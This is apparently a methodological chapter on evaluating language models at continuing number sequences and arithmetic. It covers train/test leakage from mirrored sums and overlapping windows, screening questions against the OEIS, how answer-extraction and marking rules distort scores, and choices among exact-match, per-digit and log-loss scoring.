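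Holding out both n + m and m + n prevents a model from seeing a test sum in reversed form during training. *Arithmetic addition of two integers by deep image classification networks* (2019) did this in an early experiment. But removing mirrored sums also changes what the model can learn from. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (Salah and Yevick, 2024) kept only one sum from each mirrored pair in addition modulo 53, which nearly halved the data, and the best test accuracy was 85%. Raising the modulus to 75 restored the dataset's size, and accuracy rose substantially but still fell short of 100%, so the smaller dataset had been at least part of the problem.

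Keeping mirrored pairs together can stop some methods from learning. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between examples, on addition modulo 61. The training data contained every sum except doubles such as 5 + 5, and the method got none of the doubles right. Moving one random sum from training to the test raised test accuracy to 98%, while moving sums in mirrored pairs left it near zero. Language models learn differently and may not behave this way, but a lower score after grouping the pairs isn't always due to removing a leak.

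A simple way around this is to keep the random split and report two scores, one for test sums whose mirror image is in training and one for the rest. In a 90/10 split of 9,409 pairs, about 93 of the 941 test sums have their mirror image in the test set rather than in training, which is enough to detect a large difference between the two scores.

Another option is to use a rule whose answer depends on the order of the numbers. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that trains small models on the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, with 24 held out at random. About 15 of the 24 would normally have their mirror image in training, as when 5 + 3 is held out and 3 + 5 is not. One of the toolkit's rules adds 18 to the sum if the first number is at least as large as the second, and 9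 otherwise. The answer to 5 + 3 is then 26 and the answer to 3 + 5 is 17, so copying the answer from the mirror image gives the wrong result.

The toolkit also trains a second model on the same answers in shuffled order, to measure how many held-out sums a model gets right without any rule to learn. The toolkit's simpler rule, which adds 18 to every sum, has a weaker control. That control adds a different random amount to each ordered sum, so copying from mirror images would help the rule-trained model but hardly help the control model. The rule-trained model could therefore score higher without having learned to add 18.

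### Overlapping windows

A researcher with one long sequence may cut it into overlapping windows to get more examples. A sequence of 200 terms gives 185 windows of 16 terms, each with 15 terms to show and one to predict. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 terms. Most terms belong to 16 windows, so after a random 90/10 split, nearly every test answer also appears in the training data.

Test scores can be misleading when near-duplicates appear in both the training and test data, as in research on sensor data. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained models to locate a phone in a mine from its magnetic readings. Consecutive windows of length L that start s readings apart share a fraction (L − s)/L of their readings, which is 99.86% for L = 700 and s = 1. Median precision, the share of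 predictions for each location that were correct, was 0.992 when they split the windows at random, 0.797 on phones not used in training and 0.532 on people not used in training.

Part of that drop occurs because a new phone or a new person makes the task harder. To examine the overlap itself, Platte and colleagues kept the random split but took a window every 100 readings instead of every 2. Median precision fell by 0.256, though the training set also shrank. The effect can be much smaller in other data. In two cases in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025), cutting the windows before splitting made forecast errors look about 5% and 7% smaller. The remedy in every case is to split the sequence before cutting the windows.

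### What each way of splitting supports

Holding out whole sequences prevents overlap between training and test windows, but both sets may still use the same rules. Suppose a program generates recurrences in which each term depends on the three before it. The coefficients run from −3 to 3, the last one can't be 0, and the three starting values run from −10 to 10. There are 7 × 7 × 6 = 294 rules and 21³ = 9,261 sets of starting values, which gives about 2.7 million sequences. If 100,000 of them go into training, each rule appears about 340 times, so a test on the remaining sequences would still use rules from the training data. To test new rules, the researcher has to hold out every sequence generated by some of the 294 rules.

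The same problem arises in research mathematics. An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation that has a whole number associated with each prime. Curves related by a "twist" have nearly the same sequence of numbers apart from the signs. *How Twist Class Redundancy Drives the Prediction of Traces of Frobenius* (2026) notes that earlier models could often predict the size of these numbers but struggled with the sign, as one would expect if related curves had been in their training data. Its dataset has only one curve from each group of twists. *Universal murmuration and Hecke augmentation* (2026) keeps one curve from each isogeny class, a group whose members have identical sequences. This removes exact duplicates but can leave twists of the same curve in both the training and test sets.

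A split by date imitates actual use, because the model has to handle material that appeared after its training data. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) compares several splits for predicting when programmers will remove a line of code, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.83 when lines were split by file, about 0.75 when all the lines added in one change stayed together, and 0.72 on later data. Holding out whole projects gave the lowest scores, but that split measures a different ability, transfer to unfamiliar projects.

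| Split by | New in the test | What can still leak | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | The exact sum or window | Mirror images and overlapping windows | The model can fill gaps in data it has mostly seen |
| Sequence | Every term of the sequence | The same rule with other starting values | The model can continue new sequences that follow practised rules |
| Rule family | The rule, or a whole type of rule | Equivalent rules in another form | The model can infer rules it has not practised |
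| Date | Material published after the cutoff | Old sequences in new entries, and disguises | The model can handle sequences that appear later |

People who test finished language models usually can't control the training data, so of these four they can use only the split by date. A new OEIS entry can describe an old sequence, so the new entries also need screening.

The choice of split also determines what to count when calculating a margin of error. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, simulated comparisons between two equally accurate models on data from new people. Treating every window as an independent test produced a false difference 72% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Averaging each person's results before comparing the models reduced this to 5.5%. Similarly, the margin of error for a claim about new rules should be based on the number of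 rules in the test, however many sequences each rule generates.

### Lookup during the test

A model with tools can look up a known sequence that it never memorised. *OEISLookup* (Burbery, 2023), a Wolfram Language function, sends a list of numbers to the OEIS and returns the matching entries. It needs an internet connection, so cutting off the network disables it. But a copy of the OEIS's file of terms would work offline, and computer algebra systems have built-in functions for many famous sequences. A program written by the model can also contain a stored list of terms, so the Los Alamos benchmark checks for lookup tables.

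Before the first run, the evaluator can try to reach the OEIS from the test environment and search the environment's files for a long run of terms from a famous sequence. Logging every command during the test also helps, since a model may install a package that the evaluator didn't expect.

A model with Python can also find a rule without looking anything up, by solving the equations for a recurrence in a few lines of code, much as Ganeshan's program does. This is a legitimate way to answer, but a test of what the model can infer unaided has to run without tools.

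### Screening the questions

The OEIS runs an email service called Superseeker that checks whether a sequence is a transformed version of a known one. It applies transformations to the sequence and looks up the results, and also tests for polynomials and recurrences. OEIS's *Help File for Superseeker* lists 115 transformations, including differences, running totals, taking every second term, dividing by a common factor, and adding or subtracting small numbers. Superseeker accepts only one request per user per hour, so checking 300 candidates would take nearly two weeks. The simple lookup service accepts up to 30 sequences at a time, according to OEIS's *Email Servers and Superseeker*, but doesn't apply the transformations. For a large test, it is easier to download the OEIS's file of terms and search it locally.

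1. Generate each candidate with both the terms to show and the terms to predict. Drop the first term or two before searching, as the OEIS advises, because people start the same sequence in different ways. Don't search for more terms than the entries list, or a real match will fail.

2. Normalise the terms by subtracting the first one from all of them and dividing by the greatest common divisor. Both 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 11, 25, 46, 74, 109 become 0, 2, 5, 9, 14. Do the same to the OEIS sequences from each possible starting point. With 398,000 entries and 20 starting points each, this gives about 8 million short lists, which an ordinary computer can index.

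3. Search for the normalised candidate, then repeat the search with its differences, its running totals and every second term. Taking differences exposes the disguise 15, 36, 64, 100, 145. Ignore matches with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, since the differences of every quadratic sequence normalise to that list (or its negative). Use at least ten terms, because comparing 115 transformations with every entry would mean about 46 million comparisons, and short lists of small numbers will sometimes match by chance.

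4. Remove any candidate whose shown and hidden terms both match a known sequence. If only the shown terms match, the candidate is not a duplicate, but the known sequence is a rival answer, so lengthen the prefix or drop the question.

5. Compare the candidates with one another and with any examples in the prompt. *Refnd* (2026) does something similar for short protein chains by measuring how closely each test item resembles its nearest neighbour in the training data. For sequences from a generator, it also helps to group those with the same recurrence.

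6. Build a matched set of famous sequences, with rules of the same order and degree, terms of similar length and the same number of terms shown. Take the Pell numbers, 0, 1, 2, 5, 12, 29, 70, in which each term is twice the previous one plus the one before that. The same rule starting from 3 and 11 gives 3, 11, 25, 61, 147, 355, 857. A model that continues only the Pell numbers is probably recalling the terms. A second match with a new rule, such as the previous term plus four times the one before it (3, 5, 17, 37, 105, 253, 673), also guards against recall of the rule. Screen the new sequences in both cases.

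7. Give the model both sets in random order, under the same settings, and report both scores. The score on new sequences is the better measure of inference, and the gap between the two estimates how much familiarity helps.

For example, a model might correctly continue 85 of 100 famous sequences and 60 of 100 new ones. The 25-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so familiarity almost certainly helped. A test that used only famous sequences would have greatly overstated the model's ability to infer rules. The disguised sequences removed in step 4 can form a third group. If the model gets 80% of those right, it can probably recognize famous sequences under simple disguises, and a test that screened only for exact matches would still reward recall.

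## Extracting and marking the answer

A scorer can go wrong in finding the final answer or in comparing it with the answer key, and either fault can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one:

| | Rejects a correct answer | Accepts a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | The answer is in a box, but the scorer looks only for an "ANSWER:" line | The scorer searches the whole response and finds the correct number in the working |
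| Comparing it with the key | The key has 1/2 and the response has 0.5, and the scorer compares them as text | The key has 12059 and the response has 12060, which is within the scorer's tolerance |

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much the method of finding the answer matters. Verma collected one response from Qwen3-8B to each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and applied three extraction rules to the same text:

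| Rule for finding the answer | Marked correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| The number after four hash signs, GSM8K's own marker | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| A number after a phrase such as "final answer" or a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The third rule was meant to be flexible, but it often extracted a number from the middle of the working, so it rejected hundreds of correct responses. The last-number rule did best here, but it would still fail on a response that ends "the answer is 26, since n = 5".

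### Three scorers for the same responses

On MATH-500, comparing the answers is also hard, because they include fractions, roots and algebra. Zhengze Zhou's *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) applied three scorers to identical responses from Qwen3-8B, eight for each of the 500 problems:

| Scorer | How it finds the answer | How it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Looks for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters | As text, after standardising some notation | 18.55% |
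| B | As A, then looks for a boxed answer | As A | 78.15% |
| C | Uses the default rules of Math-Verify, an open-source marking library | By computer algebra | 96.35% |

The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3 had learned in training to put final answers in a box, and it often wrote only the box. Accepting boxed answers added 59.6 percentage points, or 2,384 of the 4,000 responses.

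Checking mathematical equality added another 18.2 points. Zhou gives five examples that scorer B rejected and scorer C accepted:

| Answer key | Response |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1/2), with brackets and a different fraction command |
| 1/2 | 0.5 |
| √8 | 2√2 |
| (x − 1)² | x² − 2x + 1 |
| (p − q)/2 | ½(p − q) |

Scorer C also extracts answers differently, so the change from B to C doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the equality check. The AIME results suggest that the equality check accounts for most of the gain, because the same change added only 1.3 to 3.3 points on AIME, where answers are whole numbers and seldom need algebra to compare.

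Testing only for mathematical equality can also accept wrong answers. If a question asks for x² − 2x + 1 in factored form, a model that copies the expression from the question will be marked correct, because the expression equals the key. Questions that ask for a particular form need an extra check that the answer is in that form.

Requesting a particular answer format in the prompt can affect the answers. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B without long reasoning. It scored 81.0% on MATH-500 when told to put its answer in a box and 39.1% when told to use an "Answer:" line. Across MATH-500 and two AIME exams, 18.1% of the responses to the "Answer:" prompt had the correct answer in a box that the scorer missed. Counting these as correct raised the combined score from 35.6% to 53.7%, still far below the scores with the box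 prompt.

Sang and colleagues think the unfamiliar instruction made the model reason worse. That may partly explain the result, but the two prompts also had different scorers, and the scorer for "Answer:" lines required an exact text match. Zhou's later results suggest that text matching alone could have lowered the MATH-500 score by many points. NVIDIA's *Math (natural language)*, the documentation for another harness, recommends keeping the box because many models use it regardless of the prompt.

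### When the style of answers changes

Zhou's group noticed the problem while training models to reason more briefly. Their method, CRISP, trains a model to imitate the responses it gives when told to be concise. It cut Qwen3-8B's average MATH-500 response from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. The effect on accuracy depended on the scorer:

| Model | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|
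| Qwen3-8B, before training | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 84.97% | 85.70% | 93.00% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 84.17% | 84.55% | 91.00% |

The smaller model gained 66 points under scorer A and 8 under B, but lost 3 under C. Training had led the models to use plainer notation, which helped the scorers that compare text, and to write the requested "Answer:" line without a box more often. Math-Verify's default rules could read a number on that line, but missed answers such as "Evelyn", "B" or a set written without markup.

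A fourth scorer, which also applied Math-Verify to the "Answer:" line, recovered 129 of the 4,000 responses from the trained 8B model and 219 from the 14B, putting both models' accuracy at about 96%. It added at most 0.7 points before training, so the 8B model's accuracy hardly changed with training and the 14B's rose by one or two points. Zhou recommends using the same scorer before and after training. That is necessary but not enough, because scorer C was used throughout and still showed a loss that was mostly or entirely false.

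The format of a model's answers can produce a false result if the scorer doesn't account for it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test in which the scorer marked 154 of 400 responses correct when the model had no hint, and none of 400 when it had a misleading one. Every response marked wrong contained the correct answer followed by a source reference, as instructed in the prompt, but the scorer treated the reference as part of the answer. After the researchers deleted the references, all 800 responses were marked correct.

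### Re-marking the Open LLM Leaderboard

The largest published correction of this kind, from February 2025, was to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The leaderboard included 1,324 of the hardest problems from MATH. Its scorer accepted only answers introduced by a set phrase from the examples in the prompt. It also failed to read many intervals, matrices and percentages, and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

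Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports new marks for all 3,751 models. The average mathematics score rose by 4.66 points, or about 61 problems. Algebra scores rose most, by 8.27 points, and a few models gained nearly 90 points on one algebra subset. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek models, which usually boxed their answers, almost tripled. NVIDIA's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking. The top four places did not change in the overall ranking, which combined several tests, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

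The old scores were clearly too low for many models. But higher scores don't prove that the marking is better, since accepting more wrong answers would also raise them, and the announcement gives no error rates from hand marking. One row in its table of repaired examples shows Math-Verify parsing a boxed 41 as 4, though this may be a misprint.

### Marking by rules and by models

Instead of writing rules, an evaluator can have a language model mark the responses. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, compared the two approaches on 2,000 responses that people had marked, half of them correct. The table shows how often each marker agreed with the human verdict:

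| Marker | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 83.6% | 72.0% | 19.4% | 8.6% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 90.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 94.0% | 99.0% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.2% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 79.6% | 81.1% |

Math-Verify's low average comes mainly from types of answer it was not designed for. A marker that rejected every answer would agree with human markers half the time, so Math-Verify's 8.6% on text answers probably means that the study counted unreadable answers as marking errors, whether the answers were right or wrong.

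The models did much worse on a harder set of 1,000 responses. Yan and colleagues built this set from cases on which five models had disagreed, so it was bound to be difficult for models. GPT-4o had the best overall result at 72.6%, but 709 of the responses were wrong, so a marker that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%. Math-Verify beat every model on numerical answers (76% against 71% for the best model) and narrowly beat them all on expressions.

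*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used a set equally unfavourable to rules, made up of 168 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 gave opposite verdicts. Math-Verify was right in 10 of them (5.95%) and o3 in the other 158. Neither selected set shows how often a marker errs on an ordinary test.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of marking errors, reports that on MATH-500 a rule-based marker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model-based marker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The survey found that answer-matching rules were mostly too strict and model judges mostly too lenient, though there were exceptions.

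These rates determine what happens to a score. If a model is right on a share p of the questions, and the marker accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share r of correct ones, the reported score is

f + (1 − f − r) · p.

Suppose two models are right 80% and 60% of the time, and each marker's error rates are the same for both:

| | True score | Rule-based marker | Model-based marker |
|---|---|---|---|
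| Stronger model | 80% | 71.7% | 73.8% |
| Weaker model | 60% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Gap | 20 points | 17.9 points | 10.0 points |

The model-based marker's scores are closer to the true ones, but they understate the difference between the models by half. The strict marker is clearly better for comparing models.

Stronger model markers have lower error rates than this. A marker trained for the task can also be too strict. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a different test with the same name, gave markers full responses to university-level and competition problems and allowed them eight tokens for a verdict. On mathematics, the specialised marker xVerify-8B-I agreed with people more often than the general model Qwen2.5-7B did (81.6% against 78.2%), but it accepted far fewer of the correct responses (55.8% against 92.0%). Choosing between the two on agreement alone would therefore favour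 the marker that rejected over two-fifths of correct responses.

Model markers can also accept responses that contain no answer. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, Llama 3 70B marked single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought process:" as correct 80.6% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. Those models are old now, but testing a newer marker on a few such responses takes minutes.

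Many evaluators run the rules first and send only the rejected answers to a model. *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems, marked 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B this way. The rules accepted 739 and the model accepted another 1,753, so the rules alone found only 30% of the answers finally counted as correct. This method is sensible when answers include words, units and inequalities, provided someone checks a sample of the answers the model accepts.

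Naming a rule-based marker does not fully specify how it marks. According to Gupta and Joshi, four configurations of popular marking libraries accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correctly rewritten answers in an audit. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) describes a case in which Math-Verify rejected 1/4 because the response used a different LaTeX command for the fraction. Math-Verify accepted a very similar pair in Zhou's comparison, so the settings or the version probably differed.

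### Searching the whole response

An evaluator who has seen correct answers rejected may be tempted to make the scorer search more of the response. *MATH-500*, from the developer Liquid AI, describes a scorer of this kind for tests of small models. The scorer first removes the model's marked-off reasoning. It then takes the last boxed answer or, if there is none, an answer line, or failing that the last number. If the result doesn't match the key, the scorer checks the whole response and then each of its last 150 lines.

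The last step can credit a correct answer in an unexpected format. It can also credit a response where the right value appears on one line and is changed on the next, or where the working happens to contain the same number as the key. Most responses have fewer than 150 lines once the reasoning is removed, so the search may cover all of the working. If this rule were used to mark AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999, a model could end its response with 150 different numbers on separate lines and have a 15% chance of credit on every problem.

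Removing the reasoning first reduces the risk but doesn't always work. Liquid AI's *Evaluation Methodology* notes that some models' prompts contain the opening reasoning tag. If such a model runs out of tokens while still reasoning, the scorer can't recognise the text as reasoning and marks all of it. Liquid AI also keeps a stricter count that treats unfinished reasoning as wrong, but the published score doesn't use it.

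It is unclear how much this matters on MATH-500. Many of its answers are unusual and seldom appear by accident, and a model rarely finds the right answer and then drops it. Liquid AI could settle the question by hand-marking the responses that only the final search accepts. The same rule would be a poor choice for number sequences, where responses contain many candidate terms.

### Faults peculiar to sequences

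Consider a question that shows the sequence 3, 11, 25, 61, 147, 355, 857, 2069, 4995 and asks for the next three terms. The sequence follows the Pell numbers' rule, so the answer is 12059, 29113, 70285. A response can go wrong, or appear to, in several ways:

| Fault | Final answer in the response | Suggested mark |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands marks | 12,059, 29,113, 70,285 | Correct |
| Repeats the last term shown | 4995, 12059, 29113 | Wrong, recorded as a shift |
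| Starts one term late | 29113, 70285, 169683 | Wrong, recorded as a shift |
| Too few terms | 12059, 29113 | Wrong |
| Too many terms | 12059, 29113, 70285, 169683 | Correct, using only the first three |
| Rounded numbers | 12100, 29100, 70300 | Wrong |
| Correct formula, wrong list | 2a(n−1) + a(n−2), then 12059, 29113, 70185 | Wrong, with the formula recorded separately |

Commas cause the most trouble because they separate both terms and thousands. The list 100,121,144 could be three consecutive squares or one nine-digit number. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect has a numeric option that strips commas before comparing, which helps with a single number but would join these three squares into one. Full stops cause a similar problem in languages that use them to separate thousands. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a scorer for multilingual word problems that treats every full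 stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. It would turn a German response of 12.000, meaning twelve thousand, into 12.

Shifted answers are worth recording because they usually mean that the model found the rule but started from the wrong term. If several models shift in the same direction on one question, the evaluator should check the wording and the offset, since the answer key may be off by one term. An extra term at the end is harmless if the scorer always takes the first three. Accepting the right three terms anywhere in a longer list would reward models for listing extra guesses.

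Large terms need exact comparison. Gupta and Joshi report that one marking program accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. That would matter little for a measured quantity, but a sequence test should catch an error of one, and in this example the program would accept 12060 for 12059. Some software also stores whole numbers above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) only approximately, so two different long terms can compare as equal. Comparing the digits as text, after removing thousands separators and leading zeros, avoids both problems.

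A model marker may also ignore the order of the terms. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reproduces a marking prompt under which the order of a list doesn't matter unless the question specifies an ordered one. This is reasonable for the solutions of an equation, but a marker with the same instruction might accept the right terms of a sequence in the wrong order, such as 70285, 29113, 12059. A scorer that reads the list as a set ignores repeats as well as order, so it treats 1, 1, 2 as the same answer as 2, 1.

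### One response under four rules

Suppose a model gives this response to the question above:

> Each term is twice the previous term plus the one before it, so the next three are 12059, 29113 and 70285. Checking the last one, 58226 + 12059 = 70185.
>
> ANSWER: 12,059, 29,113, 70,185

The model had the right terms and then spoiled the last one by adding wrongly. Its final answer is incorrect, but two of these four rules accept it:

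| Rule | What the scorer compares with the key | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Search the whole response for the three correct terms | 12059, 29113, 70285 | Correct |
| Split the answer line at every comma and take the first three numbers | 12, 59, 29 | Incorrect |
| Remove thousands marks and accept errors of up to 1% | 12059, 29113, 70185 | Correct |
| Remove thousands marks and require every digit to match | 12059, 29113, 70185 | Incorrect |

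The first rule gives credit for an answer the model withdrew. The third gives credit because 70185 is only 0.14% too low. The second rule reaches the right verdict by accident, since it would also have rejected the line if the last term had been 70,285. Only the fourth rule does what the tester intended, so checking a scorer requires reading what it extracted as well as its verdict.

### A procedure for marking

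1. State the output format in the prompt, with an example from a different sequence. One good choice is a last line that begins "ANSWER:" and gives exactly three whole numbers separated by semicolons, with no commas. Try it on a few questions with every model. If some models box their answers anyway, accept a box as well, and decide in advance what to do when the two disagree.

2. Extract the answer from that line or box only, after removing the reasoning. If there is nothing to extract, mark the response wrong instead of searching elsewhere. The evaluator can still read these responses later and change the rule for every model.

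3. Test the scorer on answers with known marks before using it. These should include the correct terms in several notations, the same terms reversed, shifted by one place and with one digit changed, and an empty response.

4. Mark a sample by hand without seeing the scorer's verdicts, and include both accepted and rejected responses from every model. Suppose the scorer accepts 700 of 1,000 responses. The evaluator checks 100 of these and finds 2 wrong, then checks 100 of the other 300 and finds 15 correct. About 14 of the accepted responses are therefore wrong and 45 of the rejected ones correct, which makes the true score about 73.1% instead of 70%. The scorer rejects 45 of 731 correct answers (6%) and accepts 14 of 269 wrong ones (5%). With samples this small, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 3 points.

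5. Don't read too much into a sample without errors. If a scorer makes no mistakes on n responses, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found no wrong answers accepted by its strict scorer among 400 responses, and gives an upper limit of 3/400, or 0.75%. But only wrong answers can be wrongly accepted. If half of the 400 were wrong, the limit on the share of wrong answers accepted would be 1.5%. The comparison was also with a model's verdicts, so it would miss any error that both markers made.

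6. Use one scorer for all the models and compare its error rates between them. If it rejects 2% of one model's correct answers and 12% of another's, fix the scorer and mark every stored response again. Liquid AI's marking service never receives the name of the model, which prevents special treatment.

7. Count a missing or unreadable answer as wrong when the model caused it, and report the number. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked its scorer by hand on 500 responses, which is good practice, and found that it extracted an answer from 98.7% of them. But the study left the unreadable responses out of its accuracy figures, although it blamed the models for contradicting themselves or repeating a character endlessly. This favours a model that breaks down on hard questions. Failures of the marker are different, and the UK AI Security Institute's software records them under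 a separate label so that an evaluator can find them and mark those responses again.

8. Report whether reasonable changes to the rules alter the result. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), researchers checked 50 responses by hand, tried a more lenient way of reading answers, and varied the numerical tolerance from a quarter of its normal size to ten times. No two models changed places when they made the tolerance up to five times as large. A sequence test has no tolerance to vary, but the evaluator can report the scores with shifted answers counted as correct.

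9. Publish the full responses, the extracted answers, the verdicts, and the scorer's code with its version and settings. If the questions have to stay private, publish these for a random sample. Other people can then find marking errors and correct the scores without paying to run the models again.

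## Scoring predicted terms and choosing baselines

Once the scorer has extracted a list of terms, the evaluator has to decide how much credit it deserves. Suppose a question shows 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 and asks for the next five terms, which are 55, 89, 144, 233 and 377. Three models answer:

- Model A gives 55, 89, 143, 232, 375. It adds the previous two terms each time, but makes a slip on the third answer.
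- Model B gives 54, 88, 143, 232, 376, so every term is one too low.
- Model C gives 55, 76, 97, 118, 139, because it adds 21 every time.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the next term | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact match on all five terms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length of the correct run | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average error in size | 0.3% | 0.9% | 32% |

Exact match on the next term gives model C full credit for a rule that fails immediately afterwards. Exact match on all five terms avoids this, but scores model A's slip the same as model C's wrong rule. The number of correct terms before the first mistake distinguishes these errors, but it depends heavily on where a slip occurs. Model A would have scored 0 if it had slipped on the first term.

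Scoring predictions by the size of their error suits measurements better than sequences. Model A's errors are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, which grow as fast as the sequence itself. Its relative error therefore settles at about 0.5%, even though every term it predicts from the third onwards is wrong.

Log loss uses the model's probabilities instead of its final answer. The penalty for each term is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct term. Suppose model A predicts five terms, seeing the correct earlier terms each time, and gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. The penalties are 0.15 bits for each 0.9 and 1.74 bits for the 0.3, for a total of 2.34 bits. The chance that the model would write all five terms correctly at temperature 1 is 2^−2.34, or about 20%.

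Log loss also rewards calibrated probabilities. If a prefix fits two rules and the first is right 70% of the time, a model that gives the two answers 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.88 bits, while one that gives them 99% and 1% has an average loss of 2.0 bits, although both rank the same answer first. When a term takes up several tokens, the evaluator must multiply their probabilities and include the separator that ends the number. Without the separator, a model about to write 550 would get credit for 55.

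### Exact match on long answers

As with long sums, one wrong digit makes the whole term wrong. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an L-digit term right with probability p^L. At 99% accuracy per digit, the probability of getting a 50-digit term right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

| Accuracy per digit | 10-digit answers right | 50-digit answers right |
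|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

If each row were a newer model, accuracy per digit would have risen by only ten points, while the score on 50-digit answers would have gone from almost nothing to almost perfect. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this effect explains many reports of "emergent" abilities, which small models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. They tested models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact match on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same responses fell smoothly.

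Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets 0.5% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about 60% of the time, and so appear to lack the ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit.

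Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the score is changed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which made the original claim, had already tried scores with partial credit on three BIG-Bench tasks, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a threshold on two multiple-choice tests even when the score is the probability of the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that addition models trained with different random seeds fell into separate clusters even when scored by the loss on each answer's worst token, a continuous version of exact match.

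*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also questions how the 2023 paper detected jumps. The 2023 paper's statistic divides the range of a set of scores by a typical step between them. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the statistic is 8.5. That is below the paper's threshold, though most people would call the last step a jump.

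The 2023 paper therefore doesn't show that all progress is smooth. But for long numbers, the distortion from exact match follows from simple arithmetic, so a sudden rise in that score is poor evidence of a sudden change in the model. Plotting accuracy per digit beside it will usually show whether the model improved suddenly or gradually.

Accuracy per digit doesn't measure how close a prediction is to the correct answer. If the correct answer is 6001, a prediction of 5999 gets every digit wrong although it is only 2 too low, while 9001 gets three digits right although it is about 50% too high. An evaluator also can't safely convert accuracy per digit into exact match, because the result depends on how the errors are distributed. If 100 answers of 50 digits contain 50 wrong digits in total, accuracy per digit is 99%, but exact match could be anything from 50%, if each wrong digit is in a different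 answer, to 99%, if they are all in one. Real errors do cluster. Bie and colleagues found that most addition errors involve misalignment or particular carries, and *LEAD* (2026) reports that errors in long step-by-step tasks are concentrated on a few hard steps.

### Predicting from true terms or from the model's own

Model A made only one mistake, but it got three terms wrong because it used its own wrong term to compute the next two. If the evaluator had revealed each correct term before asking for the next, only the third answer would have been wrong:

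| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct terms | 55 | 89 | 144 | 233 | 377 |
| Predicted from its own terms | 55 | 89 | 143 | 232 | 375 |
| Predicted from the true terms | 55 | 89 | 143 | 233 | 377 |

The same model can score 2 out of 5 or 4 out of 5, depending on whether it predicts each term from the true earlier terms or from its own predictions. Using the true terms better measures whether the model has found the rule, but each revealed term also gives it more evidence, which makes later terms easier to predict. Using the model's own predictions is closer to real forecasting, in which nobody knows the intermediate terms. Log loss is normally computed from the true terms, which is one reason a model can have a good log loss but soon make errors when it continues a sequence from its own predictions.

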